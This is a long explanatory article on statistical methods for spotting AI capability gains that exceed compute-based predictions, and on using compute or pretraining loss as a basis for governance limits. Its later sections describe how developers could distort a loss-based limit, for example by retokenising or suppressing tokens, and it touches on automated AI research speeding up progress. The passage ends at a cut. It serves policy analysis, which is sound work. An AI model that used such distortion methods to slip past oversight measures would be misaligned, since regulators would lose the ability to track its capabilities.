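# Detecting AI capability gains that exceed compute-based predictions

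## What does it mean for an AI model to do better than its compute predicts?

An AI model's capability depends heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. More compute usually produces a better model, and the relation is regular enough that researchers can roughly estimate a model's performance from its compute alone. Some models do better than estimated, which may be because the developer found a better training method or better data, or because outsiders undercounted the compute. Researchers use a few statistical methods, some long used in medicine and psychology, to detect such gains and to tell large ones from ordinary improvement.

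### Compute, benchmarks and a straight line

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these figures, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. A model's compute figure normally covers only the final run that produces it. It leaves out earlier experiments and, usually, the compute used by any larger model that wrote training material for the new one.

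Capability is harder to measure. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A percentage cannot keep rising in a straight line, because weak models bunch near the bottom of the scale and strong ones near the top. So researchers often combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number and has no upper limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) built such an index from 38 benchmarks without using any information about compute. The paper then plotted the index against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same distance. The points fell roughly along a straight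 line.

The equation of that line is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number k is the return to compute: it fixes how much capability a developer gains by multiplying compute by a given factor. The number b stands for everything else, chiefly the quality of the algorithms and the data.

Suppose, for example, that k is 5 and b is 100, with compute measured in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that b is the score of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten times the compute adds 5 × ln(10), or about 11.5 points, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP should score 111.5 and one trained with 10²⁶ should score 123. Now a developer trains a new model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and it scores 117. That is 5.5 points above the score the fitted trend predicts, a difference statisticians call a residual. If k has not changed, b for this model must be 105.5. With the old methods, the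 developer would have needed about three times the compute to get the same score, because 5 × ln(3) is about 5.5.

A point can lie above the line because the developer used a better method or because outsiders underestimated the compute. If the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but outsiders believed the figure was 10²⁵, the graph would look the same as if the method had improved.

### The line moves every year

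Researchers call a rise in b algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. The name is a little misleading because most of the improvement may come from better data, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho gives gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small 2025 model, as an example of algorithmic progress. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Published estimates of the pace differ greatly, but Ho thinks the evidence is good enough to say that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year.

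This makes it normal for a new model to score above an old line. Suppose in the invented example that b rises by 5.5 points every year, which is equivalent to a threefold saving in compute. Somebody who fitted the line two years ago should expect a new model today to score 11 points above it from the usual progress alone. An observer looking for a new idea has to subtract that expected rise as well. The signal is a sudden jump in b, or a b that has begun to rise faster.

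The same care applies to how fast the best models improve. Their yearly gain is k times the yearly growth in the logarithm of compute, plus the yearly rise in b. If k is 5 and compute grows fivefold a year, the first part is 5 × ln(5), or about 8 points, and a 5.5-point rise in b brings the total to 13.5. If developers began expanding compute tenfold a year, the total would increase to 17 because of the extra compute alone. If compute stayed constant and scores still rose by 13.5 points a year, the entire gain would have to come from b.

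Recent models have been closer to the second case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the very largest runs were growing fivefold a year. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding. Anthropic has since disclosed a similar pattern. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company put most of its recent models at no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. That is at most a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Anthropic's own wording, given in a reply to the post, covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

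k can change too. The line moves up in parallel only if a better method helps small and large models equally, and Ho and colleagues assume this mainly because they lack the data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt it. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the largest runs. If it does, some of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions comes from a few old ones that help more as developers scale up, and a model could rise above the line because of an idea that is years old.

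### Level shifts and slope changes

A break in the trend can take two basic forms. In a level shift, b jumps once and then goes on rising at its former pace. In a slope change there is no jump, but b rises at a new pace from then on. The two can also occur together. Statisticians met the same problem long ago when they asked whether an event, such as a new health policy, had altered a series of measurements, and *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* sets out the standard equation. Applied to b, and with words in place of Greek letters, it reads:

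b at time t = starting level + old pace × t + jump × D + extra pace × (t − T) × D + noise

Here T is the time of the break, and D is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. A level shift means that the jump is not zero, and a slope change means that the extra pace is not zero. *Time series analysis for psychological research* describes a level shift as an immediate change and a slope change as a more gradual one. Researchers studying a health policy know T because they know when the policy was signed. People outside an AI company don't know when its staff had a good idea, so they have to estimate T as well.

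A slope change can be harder to detect early than a level shift. In the earlier example, b rises by 5.5 points a year. Three months after a level shift of 11 points, new models are 11 points above the old trend, as if they had nine times the compute. If the pace instead doubles to 11 points a year, new models are only 1.4 points above the old trend after three months, as if they had a third more compute, and a gap that small could easily be noise. After two years the surplus is 11 points in both cases, and from then on it keeps growing only under the slope change.

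Reasoning models are a real example of each form, or possibly of both at once. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to write out long working before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute. That looks like a level shift, but some of the gain comes from the extra computing power o1 uses on each answer, and reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on roughly a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked.

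The slope also seems to have changed. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Both rates are for overall capability, so they include growth in compute as well as the rise in b.

The new techniques could plausibly have changed the pace of progress by making it worthwhile to spend more compute on the later stage of training. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times more compute on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, than on everything afterwards. Tripling 1% of the budget adds little to the total, so the later stage could grow quickly at first. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that developers could not keep up such rapid expansion for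 much more than a year, because the later stage would by then take up a large share of the budget. If so, a single idea can bring a jump, then faster progress while developers exploit it, and then perhaps a return to roughly the old pace.

### Why anyone would want to know early

Governments can see growth in compute coming, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and they can count chips and buildings. They get no such warning of a new research idea, and if it works on existing hardware, its effects can appear in the next model.

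Several proposals for governing AI still rely on compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a certain number of operations and monitor the large clusters of chips that could perform them. This works only if dangerous models need more compute than the threshold allows. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the invented example, a level shift of 11 points would mean that what used to require 10²⁶ FLOP now requires about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and inspectors who only counted operations would find no violation. Barnett considers a new and far more efficient way of building AI more speculative than continued ordinary progress, but rates both as almost impossible to reverse. It is hard to see how governments could take back a published method, though they can sometimes recover smuggled chips.

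Developers have started to share a measure other than compute, pretraining loss, but it can miss gains from later stages of training. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that companies base common limits partly on it. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. An advance like o1, which came from reinforcement learning, could therefore leave the pretraining loss curve unchanged.

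The concern is greatest when AI systems do the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces their successors, so that advances that would have taken years arrive within months. They think this is possible but far from certain. Software is more worrying than hardware because an improved system can resume research almost at once, while better hardware has to be manufactured first. Faster progress would leave society less time to steer it, and some defences would still be slow. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one by one. Chan and colleagues want companies to report improvements in algorithmic efficiency to governments and outside auditors, as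 one way to detect the start of such a loop.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also focus on timing in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study. They think yearly assessments will come too late if transformative systems appear in the late 2020s. They believe existing forecasting lacks continuous insight into what models can do, and they call for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

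Three methods partly fill the gap. The first uses residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. The second converts a gain into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. The new model in the invented example has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The third tests a series of scores for a break in the trend.

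| Method | Data it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals | Scores and training compute for many models | Did this model score higher than its compute predicts? |
| Effective compute | The same data, plus a reliable estimate of k | How much more compute would the older methods have needed to match it? |
| Tests for a break | Capability scores with release dates; compute is optional | Has the pace of progress changed, and if so, when? |

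## How closely does training compute predict benchmark scores?

For an ordinary model, training compute predicts the score on a broad benchmark to within several percentage points. Epoch AI reports that among models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Individual models score above or below this trend, so judging whether a new model's score is surprising requires knowing how far models normally deviate from it. It also requires a compute figure for the new model, which the leading companies rarely publish.

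### From a list of models to a prediction

The residual method starts with a list of models with published or estimated training compute. The estimate is usually simple for an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Analysts multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and by six, roughly the number of operations each parameter needs per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

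The scores need some preparation, because a percentage has a floor and a ceiling. On a test with four options per question, guessing yields 25%. The ceiling can be lower than 100%, since some questions have wrong answer keys. Understanding AI, a newsletter, puts the practical maximum on MMLU at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A common remedy is to work out how far a model has come from floor to ceiling, and then take the logarithm of the odds:

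share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

transformed score = ln(share / (1 − share))

When scores are close to a benchmark's ceiling, a small error in the assumed ceiling can create or hide a change in the pace of progress. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, so the gains were 2.3 points and then 1.5, which looks like a slowdown. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, the transformed scores are 2.23, 2.70 and 3.15, and the two steps are almost equal. Raising the assumed ceiling to 100% makes the steps 0.22 and 0.17, which again looks like a slowdown.

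The transformation makes little difference in the middle of the range, so a slope in plain percentage points, like Epoch AI's, works reasonably well there. But the transformation is undefined for scores below chance, such as the 14% that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, got on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI notes that some weak models score below chance because they don't handle the question format correctly. The 12-point slope applies only above 10²⁴ FLOP because most models below that level struggled to beat guessing.

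The analyst then fits an equation to the whole list:

transformed score = a + k × log₁₀(training compute) + g × release date + noise

Here k is the gain from ten times the compute, and g is the yearly gain at constant compute. The b of the earlier straight line is now a + g × release date. The regression picks the values of a, k and g that minimize the sum of squared residuals. The fit has to exclude the new model, because including it would pull the line towards the new model's score and shrink its residual.

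Putting the new model's compute and date into the equation gives a predicted score. The range around that prediction is wider than the scatter of the old models, because the line itself is uncertain, and most uncertain far from the data. For a fit on compute alone, the expected spread is

expected spread = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)² / S)

where s is the standard deviation of the old residuals, n is the number of old models, x is the logarithm of the new model's compute, m is the average of that logarithm among the old models, and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. Including the release date adds terms of the same kind. Suppose there are 20 old models, s is 5 points, and S is 7.2, which means that the old models typically lie a factor of four from the average. A new model with 50 times the average compute has an x that is 1.7 above m, and its expected spread comes to 6 points. Frontier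 models usually sit at this edge of the data, so the widening affects the very models that people most want to judge.

With so few models, the 95% prediction interval extends about 2.1 times the expected spread, or nearly 13 points, on either side of the prediction. Finally, the analyst divides the new model's residual by the expected spread to get the standardised residual, which can be compared across benchmarks.

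### Why the release date belongs in the equation

Epoch AI's data include three open-weight models with almost identical training compute, about 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Llama 3-70B (April 2024) scored 22%, Llama 3.1-70B (July 2024) scored 39% and Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) scored 58%. An equation based on compute alone would predict nearly the same score for all three. There is a smaller gap on GPQA Diamond, where the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% and Llama 3.1-70B scored 45% a year later with less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

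Leaving out the date also distorts the slope, because newer models have tended to use more compute. In the previous section's invented example, the frontier rose by 13.5 points a year, 5.5 of them from better methods, while compute grew fivefold each year. In a fit without a date, all 13.5 points would be attributed to compute, and the slope would be 19 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 11.5.

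Using that slope would cause errors in both directions. A developer who kept compute constant for a year and made only the usual 5.5 points of progress would seem to have beaten the trend. If another developer used ten times the compute shortly after the last model and also found a new method worth 7 points, it would gain 18.5 points but seem to have done slightly worse than expected.

If every developer had increased compute at the same rate, no regression could separate the effect of compute from the effect of date, so small recent models and large old ones are especially valuable in the list. The date term also treats progress as smooth, but MATH scores rose unevenly across those three models. The jumps partly reflect real changes in training, and they are also part of the reason to be suspicious of a single model's residual.

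### How good the fits have been

Epoch AI found that scores on MATH Level 5 rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, a steeper slope than on GPQA Diamond but with much more noise. One possible explanation for the noise is that mathematics scores respond more to specialised training data, which developers use in very different amounts.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) used smaller models to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. The predictions missed by an average of 6 points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. The overall score is easier to predict because a model that does better than expected on one task often does worse than expected on another. An error of 15 points would therefore be normal for a single narrow task but unusually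 large for a broad average.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, published the same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a different way to reduce the scatter. They collected the scores of about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the variation. Within one family of models, such as the Llama 2 models, these abilities rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. This approach let the researchers predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, from its results on simpler benchmarks.

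Both papers came before reasoning models, which have weakened the link between compute and scores. OpenAI's o1-mini got 81% on MATH Level 5 in September 2024, 23 points above Qwen2.5-72B, which came out the same month. Epoch AI left o1 out of its trends because it had no compute estimate for the model. The 2024 slopes mainly describe models that got most of their ability from predicting text. Applying them to a reasoning model without an extra term will nearly always produce a large residual, but one that is already well known.

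### One surprising score, worked through

In a hypothetical example, a fit predicts that a new model will score 50% on GPQA Diamond, with an expected spread of 6 points, and the model scores 65%. The residual is 15 points and the standardised residual is 15 / 6, or 2.5.

If the residuals are normally distributed, about one in 160 models with no special advantage would score this far above the line. Because the spread is estimated from only 20 models, one in 90 is more realistic. At that rate, someone who checks 40 models a year has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one by luck.

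If the developer used three times as much compute as outsiders believed, then at 12 points per tenfold increase, the prediction should have been 12 × log₁₀(3), or 5.7 points, higher. The residual falls to 9.3 points and the standardised residual to about 1.5, which is not unusual. An observer who doesn't know whether the compute figure is wrong, but thinks a threefold error in either direction would be typical, can widen the spread instead. The two sources of error combine to √(6² + 5.7²), or 8.3 points, and the standardised residual becomes 1.8.

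GPQA Diamond is also short, with only 198 questions, so a score of 65% has a sampling error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 198), or about 3.4 points. A model that would get 62% on an endless supply of similar questions could easily get 65% on these. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck in which questions the test's writers chose. The 6-point spread already includes sampling error, because the older models were scored on the same questions, so adding it again would count it twice. More than half of the spread would remain even if the test were endlessly long.

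If the compute estimate was three times too low and chance raised the model's score by one sampling error, about 6 of the 15 points remain unexplained. They could come from a new idea, training on similar questions, or more inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses to produce an answer.

### Errors in the compute figures

A threefold error in a training compute estimate is plausible. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The top of that interval is more than five times the bottom, a difference that corresponds to almost 9 points on GPQA Diamond. The estimate for GLM-4 relies on a guess that the model has 200 billion parameters, and could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI based its estimate for Mistral Large on a report that the training run cost less than €20 million, and assumed a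 price per chip-hour and a rate of chip use. Even for Llama 3-70B, an open model, counting parameters and tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting chip-hours gives 9.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI used a value in between.

Random errors like these make the fitted line too flat. An overestimate moves a model to the right on the graph without raising its score, and an underestimate moves another to the left without lowering its score, so the cloud of points spreads out sideways. In the simplest case,

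fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true compute figures, on the logarithmic scale, and E is the variance of the errors. If the models typically lie a factor of four from the average and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, then V / (V + E) is 0.8, and a true slope of 15 points shows up as 12.

This flattening matters most for the largest models. If a new model again has 50 times the average compute, but this time the developer has published the exact figure, the flattened line would underpredict its score by 1.7 × 3, or about 5 points. That gap is almost a full expected spread, and it would look like progress. Corrections for the flattening exist, but they need a decent estimate of the size of the errors, which nobody outside the companies has for closed models.

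Errors in compute estimates can also be systematic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Overestimating a model's compute raises its predicted score, which shrinks the residual and can hide a real gain in efficiency. If outsiders have overestimated compute by a factor of three, they may have missed a gain of 5 or 6 points on GPQA Diamond.

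### The newest models often have no figure at all

Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond data contain 19 entries for Claude, Gemini and GPT models, but only one of them, GPT-4, has a compute estimate. The models with better compute figures are mostly open-weight ones, which tend to be smaller. Observers therefore fit the trend between compute and scores mostly to open-weight models, but want to use it to judge Claude, Gemini and GPT models.

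Training compute is still uncertain for the frontier models of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it didn't name those models or give an exact figure for any of them. In the comments on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the company's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more. Nesov thought that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fell below the ceiling, but that is also a guess. If a model could have taken anything from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, its predicted score on GPQA Diamond varies by 12 points, which is twice the expected spread in the worked example.

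An observer can still use a ceiling on training compute to show that a model beat its prediction, though not to show that it didn't. If a model is known to have used at most 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 10 points above the prediction for 10²⁶, its true residual is at least 10 points. This works only if companies say which models the ceiling covers.

### Pretraining loss follows compute more closely

Pretraining loss is a more regular measure than benchmark scores. Its formula is

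loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

Loss falls predictably with model size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the relation as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found a stronger regularity in how loss falls during training. After a simple rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes all matched, provided the researchers adjusted the training settings for size according to a fixed recipe.

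Loss should follow compute more closely than benchmark scores do. Every token in a long text contributes to loss, whereas GPQA Diamond has only 198 answers, each marked right or wrong. Within one company, the training recipe and data can also stay the same from run to run. Benchmark scores depend further on how loss relates to the ability to answer questions. Du (2024) found that this relationship was consistent under controlled conditions. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size, as long as the data, tokens and architecture were the same. On some tasks, though, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, so a score can rise suddenly even when loss improves smoothly.

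Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal relies on the connection between loss and capability. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression, which for a language model means predicting text better. OpenAI's newest models have been approaching a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in that range but does not know which ones.

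*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, fits two straight lines to loss data for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The paper plots loss against release date, but a residual analysis would need to plot it against compute. The faster fall alone therefore can't show whether OpenAI found better methods or trained much larger models.

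Three METR researchers looked for a bend matching the one in OpenAI's loss in the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index and found none, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from using many output tokens, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. This hypothesis, from a preliminary note, would explain why scores rose quickly in the years when OpenAI's loss was almost flat, and why they did not rise faster when loss began to fall.

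### What loss misses

The reply from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gives the clearest evidence that loss and capability can diverge. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of the figures. The scores are on a capability index called AECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both AECI and Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
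| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

One can apply the residual method very roughly to this table. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the tiny difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 predicts a difference of less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

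OpenAI's own series shows the same pattern over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress is generally not reflected in loss, using a regression much like the one above but with log-perplexity in place of compute. The regression predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. It accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At constant loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved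 by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace would have continued without any progress in loss.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

### How a developer could distort it

Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 1,170. Another model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 1,700 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.69, and it would seem to have reached the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this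 particular problem, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind.

The choice of text also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. Critics have also objected that recent models train more on code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's results make this less worrying, because they were much the same for web text, code and a mixture of other material.

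*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models can have the higher (worse) loss, because loss also rewards confidence. For example, on ten questions with two options each, a model that gives the right option a probability of 60% every time gets all ten right and has a loss of 0.51. A more confident model that gives the right option 99% on nine questions and 10% on the last gets one wrong, but has a loss of 0.24.

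A limit on how low a model's loss could go would give companies a reason to make the loss look worse than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick immediately, but it would be harder to judge a company that changed its tokenizer or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because it could have sincere technical reasons for either. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They still support a limit as one measure among several.

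Kaplan worries instead that such a limit would lead companies to shift their efforts to reinforcement learning. A series of loss figures would then become less informative just when people had started to rely on it.

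## How much compute is an algorithmic gain worth?

Researchers compare gains from better training methods by converting points on a capability index into compute. The result depends heavily on k, the return to compute, which researchers know only roughly. Most published estimates of ordinary progress lie between about threefold and twentyfold a year, so it is hard to tell whether a new gain, expressed as compute, is larger than usual.

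### From points to compute

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same result without it.

The straight line from the first section gives the general rule. Suppose a new method raises b by Δb while training compute stays at F. With the old method, a developer would need some larger amount, F′, to reach the same capability:

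k × ln(F′) + b = k × ln(F) + b + Δb

Removing b from both sides and dividing by k leaves ln(F′/F) = Δb/k, and therefore

compute-equivalent gain = F′/F = exp(Δb/k)

In the invented example, k was 5 and the new model gained 5.5 points, so the gain was equivalent to using about three times as much compute (exp(5.5/5) = exp(1.1) ≈ 3). The multipliers for successive gains are multiplied together, so a second gain of 5.5 points would bring the total to about nine times as much compute.

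Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gains since a reference date, puts bigger training runs and better methods on one scale, because capability then depends on it alone:

capability = k × ln(effective compute) + b at the reference date

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of two to six each year. Training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute would grow between tenfold and thirtyfold a year.

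### Estimating k and b

Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain using the capability index from their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks. The first GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that index and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year.

The first step is to find k. A single line fitted to all models would overstate k, as a fit without release dates would, because it would attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The researchers therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, where differences in capability should come mainly from differences in compute. They had enough data for only three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

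Using this value of k, they calculated b for every other model by subtracting k × ln(training compute) from its capability score. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the count excludes the larger model's compute. Among the remaining models that were at the frontier when released, b rose by 0.297 units a year. By the formula, the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by an estimated factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

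The result varies greatly with the choice of models used to find k.

| Models used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Compute-equivalent gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It means that compute explains less of the observed progress, which leaves more for b, and that each unit of b is worth more compute. A rough calculation reproduces most of the spread. If the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, effective compute must be growing by a factor of exp(0.55/k) a year. Dividing that by the fivefold growth in actual compute leaves an algorithmic gain of about 3× a year for a k of 0.20, 5× for 0.168 and 20× for 0.12.

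Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. The last row uses many more models but mixes training recipes, the bias that using model families was meant to avoid. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from 6× to 9×. An ordinary regression on compute and release date, like the one in the previous section, gave 20×.

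They also tried a method that doesn't need k. For each narrow band of capability, they found the first model to reach it, then looked for later models in the same band that used less compute. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2× to 400× across bands, with a median of about 10×. A few unusual models can produce absurd results with this method. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone to a full year gives a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million.

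### Why a doubling can go unnoticed

The same improvement can be worth very different amounts of compute, depending on k. A gain of 0.3 units is worth about 4.5 times the compute if k is 0.20, 6 times if k is 0.168, and 12 times if k is 0.12. All three values of k come from the same study.

GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the index, and o1, one of the first reasoning models, scores 2.28 at its highest reasoning setting. The two probably took similar amounts of training compute, and if so, Δb is about 0.51. That gain is worth 13×, 21× or 70× as much training compute, depending on which of the three values of k is right. Epoch AI's estimate for the same pair, based on GPQA Diamond alone, is lower, at 9×. Part of each figure again reflects o1's extra inference compute.

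If the yearly rise in b doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 units, the yearly gain in compute terms would go from 6× to about 36× at a k of 0.168. Both numbers fall within the range of 1× to 50× that the three families allow. Someone comparing one study's rate for an earlier period with another study's rate for a later one could easily miss the doubling, or find one that never happened.

Using the same k for both periods removes much of this problem, because the ratio of the two rises in b then fairly measures the change in pace, whatever the value of k. But the rises are also uncertain. With k from the original Llama family, the 95% interval for the yearly rise in b runs from 0.12 to 0.48 units, which is wide enough to contain a doubling from 0.2 to 0.4.

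The error in k also makes b seem to speed up or slow down when the growth rate of compute changes. Suppose the true k is 0.12 but an analyst uses 0.168. While compute grows fivefold a year, the analyst underestimates b's annual rise by 0.048 × ln(5), or about 0.08 units. If developers then stop expanding compute, the underestimate disappears and b seems to speed up by 0.08 units a year, about a quarter of its usual rise. This matters in practice because many recent frontier models have used little more compute than their predecessors.

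For these reasons, it is safer to express a surprising gain in months of ordinary progress than in compute. At the three families' own rates, a gain of 0.3 units equals 9 to 14 months of progress. The largest of the corresponding compute factors is almost three times the smallest.

### Earlier and broader estimates

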